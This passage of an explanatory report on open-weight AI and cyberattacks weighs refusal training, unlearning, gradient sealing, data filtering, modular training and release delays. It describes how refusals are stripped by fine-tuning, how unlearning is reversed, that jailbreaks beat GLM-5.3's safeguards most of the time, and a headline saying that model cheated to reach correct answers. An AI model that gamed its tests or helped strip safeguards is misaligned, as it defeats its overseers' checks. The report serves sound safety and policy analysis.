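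Those requests covered many kinds of harm, but open-weight models often refuse few hacking requests even before anyone changes their weights. The three that Saebo and colleagues tested refused almost nothing. Ten of their 15 refusals came from a filter at a company hosting one of the models, and that filter would not apply to someone running the model on their own computer.

### How common altered models are

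Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 copies of altered models compressed to run on ordinary computers. The number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a program automated the work in November 2025.

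An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on the same site, or about 1.7%. Neither figure is exact, because the studies searched differently and 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its results and didn't check them by hand. The altered models in the earlier count averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few very popular ones raise that average. Even the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million.

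Many users of altered models probably just want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them. 10a Labs reviewed 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models. It classed 37% as general chatbots and 16% as cybersecurity tools, which can serve attackers or defenders. It judged 25% of all the programs to be explicitly malicious.

### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

Unlearning is more ambitious, because it tries to take the knowledge away. A common approach adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

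error on material to keep − *λ* × error on material to forget

The second part rewards the model for getting the forbidden subject wrong, and *λ* sets how strongly. A higher *λ* removes more of the subject but does more damage to the model's other abilities. If the developer chose exploits as the forbidden subject, setting *λ* too high could leave the model unable to notice the missing length check.

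The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes between hiding knowledge, weakening it and truly forgetting it. It argues that only true forgetting protects against someone who has the weights, and it found no method that reliably achieves this. In one experiment, researchers restored an unlearned model's accuracy on biology questions to 64.7% without changing any weights, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. In other tests, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the entire effect of the unlearning.

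A little further training can also restore what the developer removed. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model a hazardous subject, so the knowledge must still have been there. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), a standard method had suppressed the text of the Harry Potter books, and fine-tuning on part of the text reversed it within ten steps. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

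Newer methods slow the recovery. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested one on biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or hack. After retraining on 60 samples, a model with standard unlearning answered 63% correctly and the "immunised" one answered 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also reports less recovery with its method, but it still rose as the attacker used more of the forbidden material.

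Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may protect less well against hacking than against biological misuse. Casper and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need to know harmful information if it can look it up, and they know of no safeguard against this that also resists tampering. Descriptions of software flaws are public, as are many of the fixes. An agent with no knowledge of existing exploits could read about a flaw in the parcel company's software and use general programming skill to exploit it. The survey lists as an open problem how much worse a model that had to look up the subject would do than one that already knew it.

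### Gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to block relearning. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning changes a model's current outputs but doesn't stop later training from changing them again.

Training calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how a change in that weight would affect the model's error. If the gradient is close to zero, the weight hardly moves. Many of these gradients pass through gates, small components that control how strongly a signal continues through the model. For the weights of one gate:

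gradient = *c* × *φ*′(*u*) × *h*

Here *h* is the signal entering the gate, *u* is the weighted total of that signal, *φ*′(*u*) is how sharply the gate responds to a small change in *u*, and *c* is the influence of the rest of the model. When *u* is far below zero, *φ*′(*u*) is nearly zero, so training barely changes those weights.

The developer first trains a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden material and records which gates become more active. The developer then trains those gates in the original model to stay far below zero whenever that material appears, while preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

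The hacking part of the test used WMDP's cyber questions and Zephyr-7B, a small, old model. The attacker retrained all of the model's weights for 150 steps of 16 examples each, on documents that the developer hadn't used. After 125 steps, the undefended model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.1% for the best older method and 30.2% for sealing. Sealing's lead was less than one percentage point, and an older method did slightly better on another of the paper's measures.

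Nobody tested whether the sealed model could hack. Li and colleagues did not ask it to write an exploit or attack a network, so their result has the same weakness as R1's score on OCCULT's multiple-choice questions.

The attack may also have been too weak to distinguish strong defences from weak ones. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested other unlearning methods, found that retraining recovered almost nothing when each adjustment to the weights was very small. Li and colleagues' attacker made even smaller adjustments, though the two studies used different models and data.

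Li and colleagues got a more worrying result when they tried to stop models from learning facts about 20 authors. They measured how much of the text each model could reproduce after retraining. Sealing helped on most of the smaller models. On the largest Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the developer first used different facts about the same authors, and the score was 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without it. The score with sealing fell to 45.1% only when both used the same facts. A developer can't know which examples an attacker will choose. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also about 300 times as large as that Qwen model.

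### Making the altered model unreliable

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals. He trains the model to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong once that happens. For seven of the eight models he tested, 51% to 90% of the altered model's answers to hazardous requests had a fatal flaw. An attacker who compared many answers to the same request could still recover a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on one model and 62.5% on another.

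He tested only chemistry and biology, where checking an answer takes materials and time. An attacker can check an exploit on a private copy of the software, often within seconds, so false answers would probably do much less to protect the parcel company.

### How to read a durability test

A test of this kind shows only that a safeguard withstood one attack of a particular strength. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. The defence cut one model's compliance score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of any defence in that comparison brought the score below 0.82.

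Measured resistance also depends on who runs the attack. Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result they know of from independent testers is several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker's choice of training material also affects the result. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that a model could look robust when the attacker retrained it on harmless material alone, but recover most of the forgotten content when the attacker added some of the forgotten material.

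A defence can also do well on safety tests by damaging the model so much that few businesses would want it. In one of the defended Llamas, the worst compliance score fell by 0.12, but the general knowledge score was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version.

Developers rarely publish tests of how well their safeguards withstand tampering. Casper and colleagues checked the reports for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests of deliberate tampering. None mentioned training a model to resist it. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it.

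Finally, the developer has to stop everyone who tries to remove a safeguard, because one success can be copied. If 200 people try independently and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%. Copying also spreads the cost, so removal that costs $10,000 comes to $1 each if 10,000 people download the result. A developer should therefore compare the cost of removal with the budget of the most capable person likely to publish the result, even if the typical criminal has far less.

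### Watermarks and licence terms

A watermark can at best help investigators find out afterwards which model produced a text, or whether one model is a modified version of another. It doesn't stop anyone from using a model. Users can switch off some watermarks, and although others are built into the weights, Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model can make current versions of these undetectable.

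A watermark in a model's output would be hard to detect after a hack. The parcel company's investigators might recover only a short piece of code or a record of commands, and neither has much room for a hidden pattern. Watermarks in the weights could be more useful to a site like Hugging Face, which might use them to find altered copies of a model posted under other names. With current methods, checking every model on the site would take millions of comparisons.

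Licence terms deter people who can be sued or who value their reputation. A bank will probably respect a ban on certain uses, but an anonymous ransomware gang has no reason to. Casper and colleagues add that some major developers' terms create legal obstacles to good-faith safety testing, so a licence can deter researchers more than criminals.

Hosting sites can delete models that break their rules, but they do so late and incompletely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models as breaking its content policy. Deleting the original also leaves the copies on other accounts and sites. Enforcement might achieve more against the people who make the copies, because three accounts produced 52% of those that 10a Labs found. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate.

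### Does friction still deter casual misuse?

Defenders of these safeguards can argue that even imperfect ones stop people who won't make the effort to remove them. There is some evidence for this in the number of new programs built on altered models, which rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs found that the rise began when the models became easier to install, months before the jump in the number of altered models. If easier installation led more people to build these programs, inconvenience probably deters some people.

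But most of that inconvenience falls on the first person who removes the safeguard. Everyone else can simply download the altered model. For the largest open-weight models, the main remaining obstacle is the hardware needed to run them, which is unrelated to the safeguard. Tse and colleagues expect this to limit misuse of those models mainly to well-resourced groups. About 41% of the altered models in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and models that small are much weaker at hacking than Kimi K3. But people without the hardware can rent access to an altered model. One commercial service commissioned its own and offers it alongside mainstream models.

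Friction can therefore delay opportunists, probably by days or weeks for a popular model, since Russinovich reports that altered versions usually appear within days of release. That delay makes refusal training worth including in a model that would be acceptable to release without it, but it is too short to justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

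## Can a cyber capability be left out of a model before release?

Refusal training and unlearning both start with a model that has already learned the dangerous skill. A developer could instead try to avoid teaching it, most simply through data filtering, which means leaving material on a dangerous subject out of the training data. If a model has never learned to write exploits, removing its refusals won't enable it to write them. But filtering helps only if models learn to hack from texts about hacking, and they may learn much of that skill from ordinary code.

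### The biology experiment

The best evidence for data filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. They first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", and more than 90% of the documents passed this check. A small AI model could then read the flagged documents and decide which to keep. The strictest version skipped this second check and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

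The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards, and their scores on general tests didn't suffer. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of the other defences, didn't bring back the missing knowledge. A business that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

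The attack was large for a research study but would be cheap for a criminal. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost around $140 at $4 per chip-hour. The result doesn't show what a group with $100,000 could recover, and O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to work better than theirs.

Filtering also failed when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, because the filtered models could use it. An additional defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, made this harder. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

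The tests all used questions to measure knowledge of biology. Even that was difficult, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test. The researchers had to remove questions that models could answer by guessing from the options. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on hacking. Tencent says it left exploitation data out of Hy4's training, which is the same idea, but a description of the training data doesn't show what the model can do or how quickly an attacker could teach it what was left out.

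### How GRAM confines a subject to a module

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. If the developer also wants a version with full hacking skills for vetted security testers, it has to train a second model, which is very expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. The company AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with Anthropic.

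GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a large core that handles everything else. The developer labels the training data by subject. The core learns from ordinary text. When the model trains on a security paper, the core and the security module both help predict the next word, but training always updates the module and only sometimes updates the core. Most of the knowledge specific to security should therefore end up in the module, which the developer deletes before publishing the weights.

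The output of a layer is:

*h*<sub>out</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + … + *m*<sub>N</sub>*E*<sub>N</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>in</sub> is the signal entering the layer, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, and *E*<sub>2</sub> to *E*<sub>N</sub> are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is always 1. With four modules, a developer can choose among 16 combinations. Setting a module's *m* to 0 is enough to disable it while the model runs on the developer's own computers. In an open-weight release, the developer also has to delete the module's weights, or anyone could switch it back on.

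During some of the training on ordinary text, the developer also turns on a module at random. Without this step, the core performs worse whenever a module is active, because the modules have never processed ordinary text.

### What a compute ratio of 0.61 means

Roland and colleagues measure removal by comparing the reduced model with a full model that learned from all the data:

compute ratio = *L*<sup>−1</sup>(reduced model's error) / *L*<sup>−1</sup>(full model's final error)

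*L* is the full model's prediction error on a subject at each step of its training. *L*<sup>−1</sup> gives the number of steps the full model took to reach a given error. A ratio of 1 means the reduced model predicts the subject as well as the finished full model. A ratio of 0 would mean it learned nothing useful about the subject.

In the first experiment, small models learned from children's stories on 48 topics. After the researchers switched off the module for stories about deadlines, the model predicted those stories as well as the full model had after 61% of its training, a ratio of 0.61. Switching off the module therefore removed only part of this ability, but even a model that had never seen a deadline story had a ratio of 0.65, because models can learn most of the same vocabulary and grammar from other stories.

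A ratio well below 1 can also mean only a small difference in error, because models improve slowly late in training. If the error is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, for example, a ratio of 0.61 means an error only about 5% higher.

The story experiment gave these average ratios:

| Method | Ordinary topics | Sensitive topics kept | Sensitive topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
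|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to data filtering in every column. A retraining attack using only about 33,000 tokens per topic almost completely reversed the effect of the unlearning method. The removed topics had also left traces in the stories. Given an opening about a strange whirring sound, the GRAM model wrote about a small alien when it had its alien module, and about tiny robots when it didn't.

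Better isolation made the rest of the model worse. When the core never learned from the sensitive stories, the ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on ordinary topics. When the core always learned from them, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.97. The developer has to choose a setting between these extremes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen while the model learns from a sensitive subject, but in the main experiment with real text, the core still learned from about half of the sensitive material.

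### The test that included cybersecurity

That experiment used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects. The subjects were cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM removed the subjects about as well as data filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to the full model's.

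The main results are averages over the subjects, so good results for virology could hide poor ones for cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues looked at each module separately in one test. As they turned up the cybersecurity module from off to fully on, the ratio on security papers rose steadily to about 1, while performance on general text barely changed. This shows that the module held something specific to security papers, but it doesn't show how useful that was for hacking.

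A related experiment gives a better idea of how much GRAM removed. The researchers dropped half of the labels, trained models with 400 million parameters, and deleted all four modules. The average ratio on the four subjects was 0.60. Data filtering removed less, with a ratio of 0.85, because the unlabelled papers on sensitive subjects stayed in its training data. With GRAM, much of the knowledge from unlabelled papers seems to have collected in the right modules anyway. This could be useful for removing hacking knowledge, since no developer can reliably label every forum post and code repository that teaches someone to write an exploit. But the experiment dropped labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably consistently miss the same kinds of material.

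To test whether the removal would last, Roland and colleagues retrained the reduced 800-million-parameter models on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject, going over it up to 200 times. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as data filtering did, while the unlearning method lost most of its effect. But O'Brien and colleagues' attack used almost 300 times as much text and went over it twice. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect a larger attack to recover part of the removed ability, even from a filtered model.

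They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the ratio on removed subjects fell and retraining recovered less. Retraining probably recovered less partly because it used the same amount of data at every size, while the models' original training data grew. The half a million tokens used for retraining equaled about 22% of the smallest full model's training data on each sensitive subject, but only 0.2% of the largest's.

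The falling ratio can also mislead readers about the danger, because it compares each reduced model with a full model of the same size, and the full models improve as they grow. Roland and colleagues point out that larger reduced models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. An attacker cares whether the published model can break into the parcel company, not how much better the unpublished version would have been. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also 560 times as large as the largest model in the experiment.

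The researchers never tested hacking, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Their cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and they measured success by how badly the model predicted other such papers. One of their example sentences defines the success rate of attacks that make an AI model misclassify its input. A model could predict that sentence badly and still write exploits. The core was also trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, 60 times as much text as the cybersecurity papers. If hacking skill comes mainly from code, deleting the module would leave most of that skill in place.

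After this first stage, developers train models further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Roland and colleagues don't know whether such training would weaken the separation. This could matter a great deal for a programming model, because the core might learn some of what the developer deleted from thousands of exercises in finding and fixing bugs.

### Does hacking skill come from texts about hacking?

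O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Writing exploits takes precise knowledge, such as how to get past an operating system's memory protections, but also general skills, such as reading code and learning from failed attempts. Every programmer needs those general skills, so a model developer can't filter out everything that teaches them.

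Anthropic's recent models suggest that general skill can account for much of a model's hacking ability. Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits without special training in hacking, and Anthropic says Sonnet 5's hacking skill probably emerges from its general capabilities too. However, skipping special training isn't the same as filtering the training data, because a model that learns from the public internet has probably read plenty of articles about exploits, even if nobody trained it on exploit exercises afterwards.

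Other results suggest that exploit writing also depends on specialised training. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead of it on some, but is much worse at exploiting flaws. If exploit writing depended only on general ability, their exploit results should be closer. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic says it created the gap deliberately by avoiding training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 probably differ in more than their exploit training. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

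Anthropic tried to separate the skills more directly in Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, by experimenting during training with ways to reduce the model's hacking abilities without limiting its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was 80.6% accurate on a test of reasoning about documents, compared with 57.1% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder, which also reports a large improvement in coding. But the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged Opus 4.7's hacking ability to be similar to Opus 4.6's.

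This is some evidence that a developer can improve a model's programming without improving its hacking at the same rate. It isn't clear how much the experiment contributed, and outsiders can't retrain Opus 4.7 to see whether the ability comes back, because its weights are private. The next model, Opus 4.8, was already somewhat better on most of Anthropic's cyber tests with safeguards off. A temporary delay may be enough for a closed model, because the developer can add filters to the next version, but anyone can continue training an open-weight model.

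### Did Kimi K3 miss the lessons on exploits?

Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of data filtering. It did well on general tests but never produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained plenty of programming but few complete exploits. K3 could have learned to program from them without learning how to turn a flaw into an attack.

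The explanation and the accusation behind it are both plausible but unproven. UK AISI and CAISI, which ran the tests, gave no cause for K3's weak results and called their evaluation preliminary. K3 may have been several months behind the best closed models, and the ability to write complete exploits may be among the last to appear. The CyberDualEval tests also showed that the filters let some material through. Moonshot could have trained K3 on the many exploits that security researchers publish, regardless of what Claude refused to write.

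GLM-5.2 provides a rough comparison. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested it might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In outside tests, it too matched leading American models at finding flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. Filtered answers could explain why both models have this weakness, but it could equally be that exploiting flaws is harder than finding them.

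K3's other results also suggest that such a gap might offer little protection. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at sustaining a long attack. It kept track of what it had already done, interpreted its tools' output correctly and recovered from failed approaches. On a harder set of tasks, FrontierCyber, it made progress but had no verified successes. Planning and recovering from mistakes are useful in almost any long task, so K3 could have learned them from ordinary agent training. Even if missing material did hold back its exploit writing, K3 still completed the attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

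A controlled experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train two otherwise identical models, with and without exploit material, and compare how well they write exploits before and after retraining them as an attacker would. The models would have to be good enough at programming for a difference to show, which makes the experiment expensive. A cheaper first step would be to fine-tune K3 on exploits. If a few hundred examples brought it close to the best closed models, it had lacked only a little knowledge, and leaving that knowledge out would provide very little protection.

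### What an agent could look up or relearn

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues note that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person can find it without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument is weaker for hacking, because an agent may be able to turn an article that a criminal doesn't understand into a working exploit.

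A reader raised a similar problem in a discussion of Roland and colleagues' work on the forum LessWrong, asking whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out or look up the missing knowledge. Someone replied that it would, because a closed developer could watch for dangerous material in the prompt, and because reading so much takes extra computing power. Only the second reason applies to open weights, and that computing may cost little. At the $5 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus 5, reading two million tokens of exploit guides once would cost $10. An agent might have to reread parts many times, but open-weight models are usually cheaper to run.

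Exploits are quick to check, so an attacker could also have a filtered model attempt thousands of them on private copies of vulnerable programs, then train it on the attempts that succeeded. This wouldn't require any of the texts the developer had removed.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise it has nothing to learn from. K3 failed the full tasks on ExploitBench but reached some of the intermediate steps, which an attacker could reward first. Training a model as large as K3 this way would need expensive hardware and skilled people, so data filtering would probably stop ordinary criminals for longer than it would stop a state, at least until somebody published a retrained copy.

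### The cost of a weaker programmer

Filtering hacking material out of the training data would probably damage a commercial model more than filtering out material on biological weapons. Few customers need detailed virology, but many want the model to write code. A keyword filter for hacking might look for "overflow", "injection" and "payload", which are also common in programming guides. It could easily discard an article that teaches programmers to prevent overflows by adding a length check. A second model could restore some of these documents, but it would have to distinguish defence from attack, and the experts in the CyberDualEval study often disagreed about that.

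Both Roland and colleagues and Anthropic acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a skill cleanly from general knowledge when the two overlap heavily. The developer then has to accept either a more dangerous model or one that is worse at programming. A model with less knowledge of exploits may also write less secure code, because it is less likely to identify how an attacker could misuse that code.

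GRAM has its own drawbacks. In the story experiment, its core reached a ratio of 0.94 on ordinary topics. At that ratio, a commercial model that cost $100 million to train would be about as good as one that had stopped training $6 million earlier. Developers would also have to rebuild part of their training software, and Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use the method in its products. Rivals that didn't use GRAM could publish a slightly better programming model, which attackers could download instead.

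A developer could recover some of the cost by publishing the reduced model and selling access to the full one. Verified security testers would use the full model on the developer's computers, where the developer could monitor them. Giving testers the module itself would be riskier, because anyone with a leaked copy could restore the missing knowledge to the public model. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model had about 49 million parameters, which would fit in a file of roughly 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

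The simplest measure is to skip specialised exploit training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. It requires no filter or new type of model, and the parcel company's programmers would lose little they use every day. A developer whose model is close to a capability threshold could reasonably start there, but would still have to test the finished model.

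## What do developers and governments restrict today?

Few developers try to weaken a dangerous ability inside a model, though Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.7. In 2026 developers and governments more often controlled when a model was released, who could use it or who could buy it. The table groups the main measures by what they restrict.

| What the measure restricts | Closed models | Open-weight models |
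|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the open market | Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks |
| A capability | Filters block exploit writing | Tencent says it left exploitation data out of Hy4's training |
| The user | Only approved organisations get the strongest hacking models | US lawmakers want to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies |
| The use | Terms of service, which the developer can enforce by closing accounts | Licence terms and criminal law |

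GLM-5.3 is a good test of these measures because it can write exploits, comes from a Chinese company and has been available to download since August 2026.

### Z.ai's two-week hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It delayed the weights because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported. The company had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws during training, but hadn't expected it to improve so much at exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai published these scores in its model card, *GLM-5.3*:

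| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed out of 869 (six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Both GLM models share a base model, so further training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score. Training the model to find flaws may have made it better at exploiting them, though some of the training tasks probably rewarded exploits too.

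During the hold, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings while Z.ai worked on its safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, these included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the last is built into the weights. Z.ai conceded that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

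The hold delayed downloads of GLM-5.3, but customers could use the model through Z.ai's coding products and API from the first day, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Subscriptions started at $18 a month. Z.ai could at least monitor those customers. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws.

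Moonshot had also announced a model before publishing its weights, presenting Kimi K3 in mid-July and promising the weights for 27 July. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, thinks Z.ai's reason for waiting mattered more than the delay itself, since the company usually releases its models quickly. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned that open-weight models with near-best hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

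### What happened when the weights came out

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. The full model is 1,508 gigabytes, but the company Unsloth offered compressed versions as small as 217 gigabytes the same day. Cornelißen calculates that a 467-gigabyte version just fits on an Apple computer costing about €10,000. The model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. One user can download a model many times, so the download count doesn't measure how many people ran it.

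Outside testers soon confirmed that the model was good at hacking. On 17 September the US agency CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. It put the model about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

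Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but results from the security company Irregular support its findings. Irregular gave the published model 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

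So the hold didn't produce safeguards that would stop an attacker. It may have improved the model's safeguards a little, but nobody has published a comparison of the model before and after those two weeks.

Cornelißen doubts that the release makes attacks much easier, because anyone who can afford the hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a closed model. This argument is fair for finding flaws, which closed models often allow, but weaker for exploits, because the filters on the best closed models block many requests for them.

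### Trusted access to closed models

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive use (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Approved organisations could use the model while everyone else had to wait. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, says both programmes give leading security companies and researchers access to find flaws in major open-source projects.

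Z.ai also gave its partners early access, but the programmes work differently:

| | Glasswing and Daybreak | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the strongest version | Approved organisations | Partners for two weeks, then everyone |
| Where it runs | On computers the developer controls | On anyone's computers |
| What happens if a user turns out to be an attacker | The developer can end their access | The attacker keeps the model |

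Trusted access also lets a developer relax its safeguards for people it has checked. In June, OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If OpenAI had published that model's weights, criminals would have had it too.

The main drawback is that the developer chooses which defenders get help. The parcel company is too small to join Glasswing. It benefits if a participant repairs the operating system on its servers, but nobody in the programme will look at the tracking form its own programmers wrote. Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. An open-weight release gives the parcel company such a tool, but also gives it to attackers.

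A government can also decide who may use a closed model. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 in June, and that Anthropic then suspended the model worldwide. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the government's decision, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. This gave foreign developers an alternative that Washington couldn't shut down. The suspension of Fable had ended by July, when Hugging Face's staff tried to use the model to investigate a break-in at the company. No government could suspend GLM-5.3 this way, because its users don't depend on Z.ai's computers.

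### How much time does a delay buy?

A delay protects people only if someone uses it to find flaws, write fixes and install them. Z.ai had started this work before it announced GLM-5.3. My Big Plunge reports that its GLM models had by then found about 2,400 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that only 53 of the flaws were public. Z.ai kept the rest secret while it notified the projects' maintainers, so some may already have had fixes.

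That secrecy became less useful on 28 August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, use it to search the same projects and perhaps find the same flaws. Maintainers who first heard of the flaws in mid-August had about two weeks to fix them before then.

Installing the repairs takes longer still. Suppose a repair exists on the first day, and half of the machines that still need it get it every *h* days. The share repaired after *t* days is:

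share repaired = 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

The table compares Z.ai's 14 days with the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Half of the remaining machines get the repair every | Repaired after 14 days | Repaired after 143 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 96% |
| 60 days | 15% | 81% |
| 180 days | 5% | 42% |

These speeds are only examples, and real ones would be lower because someone first has to find each flaw and write the repair. Two weeks is clearly too short for most systems. It might be enough for the parcel company to scan its tracking form and add the missing length check, but a hospital that updates its machines twice a year would barely benefit from the delay.

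Most of the defenders' preparation time therefore came from the lag between closed and open-weight models, which AISI measured at four to seven months. Z.ai's hold added a little more. Defenders can use the lag only if they have access to the closed models and the filters don't block their work. If an open-weight model were ever the first to gain a dangerous ability, defenders would have no earlier closed model to prepare with, and a two-week hold would give them only those two weeks.

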